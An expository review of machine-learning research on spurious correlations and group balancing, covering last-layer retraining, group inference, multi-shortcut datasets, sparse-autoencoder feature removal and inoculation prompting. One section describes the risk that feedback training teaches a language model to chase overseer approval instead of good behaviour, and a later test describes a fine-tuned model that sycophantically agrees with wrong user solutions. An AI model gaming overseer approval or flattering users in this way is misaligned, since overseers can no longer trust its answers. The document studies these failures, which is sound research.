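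Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when their balance was worse. A retrained last layer did about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same group ratio, most closely on CivilComments. More balance generally helped, but on MultiNLI worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Earlier comparisons had also suggested that group balancing gives too much weight to negation in MultiNLI.

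The result was the same on the unmodified benchmarks. With the same imbalance in both stages and no class balancing, retraining the last layer either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ordinary training. For this test, the held-out Waterbirds images came from the training set, not the more balanced validation set.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* therefore attributes most of the "free lunch" to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had trained the whole network with class resampling, under which worst-group accuracy collapses on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer reverses much of that collapse. For example, class reweighting produced a very poor CelebA model, but class-balanced retraining brought it to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. A few combinations of balancing methods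 on CelebA and CivilComments beat every class-balanced network by at least one standard deviation. These gains may be due to chance, since each setting had only three runs, or to the particular examples in the held-out set.

The balancing method also matters when researchers retrain only the last layer. On CelebA, DFR consistently did better with subsampling than with resampling or loss reweighting, no matter how they had trained the rest of the network.

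### Balancing groups without labels

Some methods improve the group balance of the held-out data without knowing the groups. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trains a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data. It then retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving each example i a weight proportional to

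β_y·exp(−γ·p_i).

Here p_i is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples with label y, and γ is a constant the developer chooses. If γ is zero, only β_y remains and the method is class-balanced retraining. As γ grows, examples the first network got wrong gain weight. With γ = 4.4, an example with a probability of 0.10 counts about 50 times as much as one with the same label and a probability of 0.99.

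A network that relies on a shortcut does worst on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label, so most of the added weight goes to minority groups. The four groups in Waterbirds range from about 1% to 73% of the data, but with γ = 4.4 they received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight.

The weights must come from held-out data because the network assigns a probability near 1 to almost every correct label in its own training data, which would make exp(−γ·p_i) nearly the same for all examples. The formula also can't separate minority examples from mislabelled ones, since both get a low probability. A second penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one, which limits how much a few difficult examples can change it. Qiu and colleagues still chose γ using a validation set with group labels.

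LaBonte and colleagues instead propose SELF, which fine-tunes the last layer on held-out examples for which the final network and an earlier version of it make different predictions. These examples contain a larger share of the worst group than the held-out data as a whole. SELF reached 83.9% on CelebA, about ten points more than class-balanced retraining, and it can work with as few as 20 labelled held-out examples. It too used group labels to choose settings.

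### What a new last layer cannot repair

A new last layer can only use information that the earlier layers pass to it. Besides the failure on cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit on ImageNet, where networks often rely more on texture than on shape to classify objects. When the two conflicted in tests, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

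The useful information may also get lost just before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and reported significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A last layer can also work well on features that still contain the shortcut. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with various methods, froze the features and fitted a new last layer to the original, unbalanced training data. They also trained a linear classifier to predict a person's sex from the same features.

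| | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, new layer from unbalanced data | Accuracy in predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 93.4% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |

Always answering "female" would predict sex correctly for 61% of the test images, so the features contain a lot of information about sex. The drop for DFR is unsurprising because its features come from ordinary training. The drop for group DRO is more informative because that method trains the whole network. This drop is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO mainly improves the last layer. When Deng and colleagues fitted the new layer to balanced data instead, worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84% for all the networks.

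These results do not show that the original group DRO classifier used sex to predict hair colour. Deng and colleagues point out that a feature can be available to a new classifier even if the old one did not rely on it. The new layers were also fitted differently from the original ones, which could account for part of the drop.

They propose penalizing the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair label during training. Added to group DRO, this penalty raised worst-group accuracy with the new last layer trained on unbalanced data from 40.7% to 64.1%, and lowered the accuracy in predicting sex to 72.2%. But after 30 more epochs of ordinary training of the whole network on the unbalanced data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 44.4% with the penalty, little better than the 42.6% without it. A developer who adapts a balanced model to new data with the old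 imbalance therefore has to balance that data too.

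## Tests with group labels missing, wrong or incomplete

To balance groups, developers need to know that the data contain a shortcut, which feature it is, and its value in each training example and in the validation examples they use to choose a model. The standard benchmarks supply all this information, but any of it may be missing from other datasets.

### Not knowing the shortcut

Developers who don't suspect a shortcut have no reason to rebalance their data, and ordinary tests may not alert them to it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022) discovered that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The original validation images of cartons have no watermark, so the only hint of the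 shortcut was that the network recognised just 48% of them. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) lists hospital tags and medical devices in chest X-rays as other possible shortcuts for which the dataset has no labels.

Knowing that a shortcut exists is not enough to identify it. In the version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird, the same images and labels could train a bird classifier or a landscape classifier, and the data don't show which one the developer wants. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a general result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. Methods without group labels therefore need an extra assumption, usually that the network learns the shortcut earlier or more strongly than the core feature. Some methods assume that simple features such as colour are shortcuts, which is wrong when the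 task is to classify colours.

Alavi also tested a program, MD-PEEL, that searches for the shortcut. It compares images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong with images that it gets right by a wide margin. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that the background matters. The program then edits that feature in the images and checks whether the classifier's scores change. It identified the background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA. Retraining on automatically edited images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0% on Waterbirds but didn't help on CelebA, where it was 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

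### Just Train Twice

More often, developers know the shortcut but have its value only for a small validation set. For this case, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs.
2. Collect all the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example of the error set λ times and every other example once.
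4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way.

The first model's training has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training example, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs and worse with much shorter or longer training. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three methods, then describes the error set. In the last two columns, "worst group" means the group on which ordinary training does worst.

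| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of worst group in error set | Share of error set from worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

On average, Just Train Twice closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But most of its gain over ordinary training disappeared when Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally.

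The last column shows that most of the repeated examples don't come from the worst group. On Waterbirds, the reported rates imply an error set of about 257 images. About 49 are waterbirds on land and 69 are landbirds on water, but 136 are waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. On CelebA, blond women make up about three quarters of the error set. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies these examples because their labels are rare. Just Train Twice is therefore partly class balancing, which may explain why plain class resampling did at least as well in later comparisons.

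The extra weight on the rare label helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The benefit thus depends on how much weight each group receives and hardly at all on which examples in the group receive it.

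### Inferring groups from a fully trained model

Some later methods infer groups from a fully trained model, so they don't require tuning T. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) freeze the features of an ordinarily trained network and average them for each label. They treat an example as a minority example if its features are closer to another label's average than to its own label's average.

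A two-feature model shows when this works. Let the core feature equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the shortcut equal +B or −B and match the label's sign with probability ρ. The average for the label +1 is then ((2ρ − 1)B, 1), and the average for −1 is its mirror image. A minority example with label +1 lies at (−B, 1), which is closer to the wrong average if

(2ρ − 1)·B² > 1.

B has to exceed only 1.05 if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, but 2.24 if it is right 60% of the time, so the method can miss a weak shortcut.

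Once they have the two groups for each label, Li, Liu and colleagues average the group means with equal weight to estimate the label's mean in balanced data. They rescale the features to bring all examples of a label closer to this mean, then fit a new last layer to equal numbers of examples drawn from each group.

The method's worst-group accuracy averages 82.0% over the four benchmarks, the same as group DRO and slightly above DFR's 81.5%. Its average is this high because of CivilComments, where it reaches 79.5% and the comparison lists DFR at 70.1%. LaBonte and colleagues measured 81.8% for DFR on that dataset, so the lead over DFR may not be real. On the other three benchmarks, the method averages 82.8%, compared with 85.3% for DFR and 86.0% for group DRO. Li, Liu and colleagues also fit the rescaling on the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which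 require group labels to construct, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that this balance gives the method an advantage.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses blur instead of distance. The idea is that a network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples one by one, so its predictions for the minority examples are more fragile. Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. Flagged and unflagged images of each label form four inferred groups, and Kumar trains a new network on equal draws from all four.

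On Waterbirds, this procedure flagged about 70% of the images in both minority groups, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for resampling with the true groups. These figures come from one run on one dataset. The 57.3% baseline, from ordinary training, is also weak, since carefully tuned ordinary training has reached 85.5% there.

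Of the 462 flagged images, 293 belong to majority groups. Kumar argues that such false flags matter less than missed minority images, because extra weight on a majority image does little harm. To help test this argument, the table shows each group's share of the total weight, calculated from the flag rates. Each of the last two columns shows the shares with one type of error removed and the other kept.

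| | Original data | Kumar's groups | Same false flags, no misses | Same misses, no false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 41.1% | 39.5% | 24.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 25.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 25.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 36.8% | 34.9% | 24.6% |

By this measure, false flags are the larger problem. With Kumar's groups, the background still matches the bird in 78% of the weighted data. Without the misses this figure would be 74%, and without the false flags it would be 49%. Each inferred group receives a quarter of the weight, so falsely flagged images take some of the weight intended for minority images. When the detector misses a minority image, most of that image's weight goes to the minority images it found.

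Misses, by contrast, mean that the network effectively learns about waterbirds on land from 39 images instead of 56. Kumar didn't vary the two errors separately, so which one lowers accuracy more is an open question.

### Wrong group labels

The same dilution occurs when annotators or programs mislabel the shortcut, and it affects small groups most. Suppose CelebA's labels for sex were wrong for a random 5% of the images. About 1,140 blond women would be labeled as men, along with about 1,320 correctly labeled blond men, so nearly half of the images labeled as blond men would show women. Group balancing with these labels would still leave the odds of being blond 2.7 times as high for women as for men, compared with about 15 times in the original data. With an error rate of 1%, the ratio would be 1.3.

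Real errors can be far larger when a program infers the labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used SpRAy, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. In the worst case, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a minority group had the right shortcut label. Correction methods usually worked less well with these labels than with the true ones.

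### Choosing a model without group labels

The table shows how some methods that train without group labels choose their settings and stopping point. The first five use validation group labels, according to Liu and colleagues, *SAGE*, Qiu and colleagues, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also classes Just Train Twice and CnC as supervised by validation groups. The last two come from *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024).

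| Method | Replacement for group labels in training | Basis for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Errors of a briefly trained model | Validation group labels |
| Learning from Failure | Errors of a deliberately biased model | Validation group labels |
| CnC | Predictions of an ordinary model | Validation group labels |
| AFR | Low probabilities from an ordinary model | Validation group labels |
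| POTER | Similarity to a reference distribution | Validation group labels |
| CoBalT | Concepts found in the images | Worst accuracy over inferred groups |
| EVaLS | Losses of an ordinary model | Inferred subsets with different correlations |

Published comparisons don't always record that a method used group labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* lists Just Train Twice as using no validation group labels. But the accuracies it gives, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned for worst-group validation accuracy, which requires those labels.

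When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds. That of Learning from Failure fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. They found that tuning for average accuracy typically selects a weaker L2 penalty and longer training, and example weights lose their effect under those conditions. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* reports that without validation group labels, many group-inference methods do worse on CelebA than ordinary training. CoBalT, the method it proposes, did much better than the others even when the model was chosen by average accuracy.

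A small number of validation labels may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) gave 82.2%, slightly more than the full set. At the original proportions, a twentieth contains about seven waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and nine blond men in CelebA. A single image changes the measured accuracy for such a group by more than ten points, so these results may be partly due to luck.

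A small set of examples with group labels can also be used to predict group labels for training. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model on a few group labels to predict the groups of other examples, then applies group DRO to the predicted groups.

### Several shortcuts at once

Developers may also have complete labels for one shortcut and none for another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this situation. Each image shows an urban car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck. The background is urban or rural, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow appears next to the car. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the images. The two are independent given the type of car, so neither matches in only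 0.25% of the images.

The table gives test accuracy, calculated from the gaps that Li, Evtimov and colleagues report. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Shortcut labels used | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None in training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
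| Group subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Balancing the background fixed the background shortcut but lowered accuracy by 30 points on images where only the object misleads. Balancing the object fixed the object shortcut but lowered accuracy by 49 points on images where only the background misleads. Li, Evtimov and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 28.4% to 56.2% when the background was balanced and to 30.7% when the object was, so reporting only that measure would have hidden both drops.

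Alavi explains the pattern with a linear model in which each feature adds evidence for or against a label. A feature that matches the label in a share ρ of the training data contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.9 for each UrbanCars shortcut. Suppose the car itself contributes 2.2, as it would if its appearance matched the label in 90% of the images. When only the object points to the wrong label, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the classifier is right. If the background no longer predicts the label in the training data, it contributes nothing, so the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the classifier is wrong. When both shortcuts point to the wrong label, the same change raises the total from −3.6 to −0.7, but the classifier is still wrong.

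In this model, the classifier gives the object the same weight as before, but the background no longer helps offset a misleading object. The UrbanCars results therefore don't prove that balancing one shortcut makes a network rely more on the other. Alavi proves that in the linear model, removing another shortcut can lower accuracy on individual groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

Tests on photographs agree with the theory, although Alavi removed the shortcuts by editing images rather than by balancing groups. In a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark as a second shortcut, replacing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the edits also removed the link between watermark and label. The 3.8-point drop is much smaller than the one on UrbanCars, probably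 because the pretrained network recognises birds well.

Inferring the groups doesn't avoid the problem. After one epoch of ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore corrected mainly for the background when its first model trained for one epoch, and mainly for the object when that model trained for two. On images where only the other shortcut misleads, it was less accurate than ordinary training in both cases.

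Using both sets of labels avoids the trade-off but makes the groups very small. With k two-valued shortcuts and two labels, there are 2^(k+1) groups, so UrbanCars has 8 and a dataset with ten shortcuts would have 2,048. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training images for each type of car, which leaves 10 in each of the smallest groups. Subsampling therefore keeps only 80 of the 8,000 images, which helps explain why its average accuracy is 71.1%. With a third shortcut of the same strength, the expected size of the smallest groups would be half an image, and reweighting cannot balance a group that has no images.

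If developers know which features are shortcuts and can alter them, they don't need a label for the shortcut's value in each example. Li, Evtimov and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between images of different types of car. They trained a separate last layer for each kind of change and combined the layers' predictions. Accuracy was 90.8% when both shortcuts were misleading, far above any result in the table. The swaps were easy because the researchers had assembled the images from separate parts. Editing a person's sex out of a portrait is much harder.

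### Balancing everything or one named feature

Balancing each shortcut separately also avoids tiny groups, but combinations of shortcuts can still predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows this for text. It starts from other researchers' proposal that no single word in a dataset should predict the label, because any word can mislead in some context, as "amazing" can in a sarcastic review.

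Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no word predicts the label by itself. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and the same argument applies to longer combinations.

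Balancing all combinations of features would leave nothing to learn. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two binary digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither digit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. If each pair of digits had to appear equally often with both labels, no classifier could learn the rule. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation while keeping enough useful information.

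Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, so readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a model without any would often have no basis for an answer. They would prefer to train models on richer contexts and let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

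Most of this argument doesn't apply to balancing one named feature. In the digit example, balancing the first digit changes nothing, because that digit is already independent of the label and the pair still determines the answer. More generally, a model can still use any other feature that separates the labels among examples with the same shortcut value after group balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky mainly have in mind broader methods, such as filtering out every example that is easy for a model. They accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations, and they make an exception for social biases, where the default is what developers want to remove.

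Two of their points do apply to a single feature. The balanced feature can still predict the label in combination with others, as in the example of the portraits with different lighting. Balancing also removes a default that is useful when other evidence is missing. If a portrait is too dark to show the hair clearly, the person's sex is weak but real evidence of hair color in the original data, and a classifier trained on balanced data no longer uses it. That loss is easy to accept for blond hair in CelebA but harder to accept for negation in MultiNLI, since a word such as "not" may be a genuine sign that two sentences contradict each other.

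## Language model experiments that use balanced data as the ceiling

Group balancing needs at least one example in every group. If the shortcut matches the label in every training example, the groups where they disagree are empty. The weight n/(4·n_g) is then undefined for those groups, resampling has nothing to draw from them, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would discard all the data. Some language model experiments test methods for this case that don't use balanced data, with a model trained on balanced data as the ceiling for what those methods could achieve.

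### Why empty groups matter for alignment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that nearly all earlier methods against shortcuts need some labelled examples in which the shortcut predicts the label less well than the core feature does. Methods that infer groups need them too, because they can't find minority examples if there are none. Some tasks have no such examples, for instance when the inputs for each class come from a different source.

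Training on human feedback may be another such task. Developers want a language model to behave well, but they train it on whether a human overseer approves of its answers. On easy tasks, where overseers can judge every answer, approval and good behaviour predict the reward equally well. On harder tasks, a bad answer can look good, so overseers may approve of it. Marks and colleagues cite this as a reason some researchers expect sophisticated models to end up misaligned, meaning they would pursue something other than what their developers intended.

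Here the shortcut is the overseer's approval and the core feature is good behaviour. The empty groups are bad answers that overseers approve and good answers that they reject. To fill these groups, someone would have to recognise which answers the overseers misjudged and label them correctly, which may not be possible on tasks too hard for people to judge.

Marks and colleagues argue that a shortcut is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts the label. The training data can't show which features the model was meant to use, so their method, SHIFT, relies on a person to inspect the model's internal features.

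### Removing features by hand

To test SHIFT, Marks and colleagues drew two sets from Bias in Bios, De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection of short biographies. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They used only the ambiguous set to train a linear classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

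Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so a person can't easily say what they represent. SHIFT instead uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as words associated with women. The method has four steps:

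1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the ambiguous set would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with a large effect.
2. Inspect the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the ambiguous set with those features still at zero.

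The first step found 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", so 50% is ideal.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
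| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Balanced reference model | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Since the four groups are equally large, the first two columns determine the average accuracy on the two groups that fit the pattern and on the two that break it. Before editing, the classifier correctly classified about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 24% of the male nurses and female professors. With SHIFT and retraining, accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose to about 91%, although the classifier had never trained on a biography from either group.

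Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method that also works without balanced data, classifies a text by its similarity to a list of chosen concepts. It improved worst-group accuracy less than SHIFT did. In another comparison, Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy on the balanced set. They call this a skyline because it uses gender labels, but its reported worst-group accuracy of 62.9% is below that of the human judgements. The 62.9% can't be right if the other two figures are, because those imply an average of 84.2% on the two groups that break the pattern. If one group were at 62.9%, the other would have to exceed 100%.

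### The normalised score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, express such results as a fraction of the possible improvement:

score = (A_method − A_base) / (A_reference − A_base).

A_base is the classifier's accuracy before editing, A_method is its accuracy after editing, and A_reference is the balanced reference model's accuracy. A score of 0 means the method did not improve accuracy, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference model's accuracy.

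On profession accuracy, SHIFT scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, without retraining and just over 1 with it. On worst-group accuracy, it scores 0.76 without retraining and 0.96 with it. The worst-group scores are lower because profession accuracy averages over all four groups. Without retraining, SHIFT classified 76% of its worst group correctly and about 93% of the other group that breaks the pattern. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the accuracy measure used.

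A score above 1 is possible because the ceiling is only a convention, and a poorly trained reference would raise every method's score. The score is also more sensitive to errors in A_method when the gap is small. A one-point error changes the score by 0.03 with the 31-point gap in profession accuracy, but would change it by 0.5 with a two-point gap.

Karvonen and colleagues use the score to compare sparse autoencoders, assuming that a better one separates gender from profession more cleanly. They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and added a second dataset of Amazon reviews. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so its mistakes probably had little effect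 on the comparison. In a faster variant, a classifier trained to predict gender selects the features. This variant is useful for comparing autoencoders, but it needs the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to work without.

Calculating the score also requires balanced data, to train the reference model and to measure accuracy. Marks and colleagues had such data but withheld them from SHIFT. A developer who really has no examples for some groups could apply SHIFT but couldn't calculate its score.

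### The same test on larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. It also reports results for Pythia-70M, but the figures for SHIFT and the unedited classifier are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so they were probably copied from that earlier work. The paper's method, CircuitLasso, ranks the features of a single layer by linear regression, with a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. A person still decides which features relate to gender.

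| | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier before editing | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
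| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Balanced reference model | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Without retraining, SHIFT did much worse on these models than on Pythia. Its normalised score on profession accuracy was 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.86 on Pythia. It still removed most of the dependence on gender, since gender accuracy fell to 51.6% and 52.8%. But average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, calculated as before, fell from about 99% to 74% on the smaller model and 80% on the larger one, because removing the features had damaged the classifier's ability to recognise the professions.

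Retraining repaired the damage, so the remaining features must still have contained enough information about profession. The retraining used the ambiguous set, where gender still predicts the label perfectly, but the shortcut did not come back, presumably because the main gender features stayed at zero. It did come back when Deng and colleagues fitted a new last layer to unbalanced photographs.

Several methods exceed the reference by at most 1.2 points, and on Gemma-2-9B, three methods in the table have a worst-group accuracy within one point of the reference. Such methods are now too close to rank by accuracy on this test, and Yin and colleagues mainly claim an advantage in speed. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, excluding the time people spent inspecting features.

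### Asking for the shortcut during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model on flawed data and change only the training prompts, adding to each a sentence that asks for the unwanted behaviour. They leave this sentence out in normal use. The model is meant to learn to show the behaviour only on request.

In one of their tests, Wichers and colleagues train Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contains a review and a list of the topics it mentions, such as food, service or ambiance. To create a shortcut, they filter the training data so that every review that mentions ambiance has a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review has a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The five ratings and two values of the shortcut form ten groups, and the filter empties five of them. The added sentence states the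 pattern, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others.

The test data have the opposite pattern, so a model that relies on ambiance does badly. Wichers and colleagues averaged their results over at least ten training runs and compared them with those of a reference model trained on data without the correlation. The best of the six added sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than a baseline that trains on ordinary prompts and adds a corrective instruction only at test time.

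The reversed test data make the reference a less reliable ceiling. A model that had wrongly learned to rate reviews lower when they mention ambiance would have an advantage on this test and could outscore the reference without being better at recognizing sentiment. A test set in which reviews at every rating mention ambiance equally often would remove that advantage.

Sentences that named the wrong topic, such as food or the irrelevant "shoe size", did much worse. A simple model in the paper helps explain why. Let T* be the strength of the behaviour that the training data reward, and T_s its strength in the original model when the prompt contains the added sentence. The behaviour that the model learns for ordinary prompts is then about

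k·(T* − T_s),

where k measures how well the effects of training carry over from one kind of prompt to the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the data reward rating reviews 2.5 points higher if they mention ambiance, and that k is 1. If the added sentence alone makes the original model rate them 2 points higher, training only has to add half a point, and this is all that carries over. A sentence about food doesn't affect how the model treats ambiance, so the model learns the full 2.5 points.

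The results broadly fit this account. Accuracy after training was higher for sentences that brought out the shortcut more strongly in the original model, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was weaker for other behaviours, at 0.57 to 0.69.

Like group balancing, inoculation prompting therefore requires developers to know the shortcut, but they don't need to know its value for each example or have any examples that break the pattern. The topic lists made the shortcut easier for the model to detect, but the method also worked in a second test without them, where the shortcut was the mention of food.

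Another test in the paper is closer to the concern about overseers. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on maths problems where the user proposes a solution that is always correct, so agreeing with the user always gives the right answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often agreed with wrong solutions too. The reference model's training data included corrections of mistaken users. Most of the added instructions to treat the user as correct reduced the unwanted agreement, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

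### A comparison without a balanced reference

The choice of fine-tuning method might affect how strongly a language model learns a shortcut. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

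Shuieh and colleagues built nine datasets for arithmetic problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a word limit. In some, the preferred answers contain an irrelevant detail, such as a date, that the rejected ones lack. In others, the training answers cover only a narrow range, such as arithmetic answers between 1 and 5. The flaw affects either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained 162 models, one for each combination of dataset, flaw level, three sizes of Llama 3 and three training methods.

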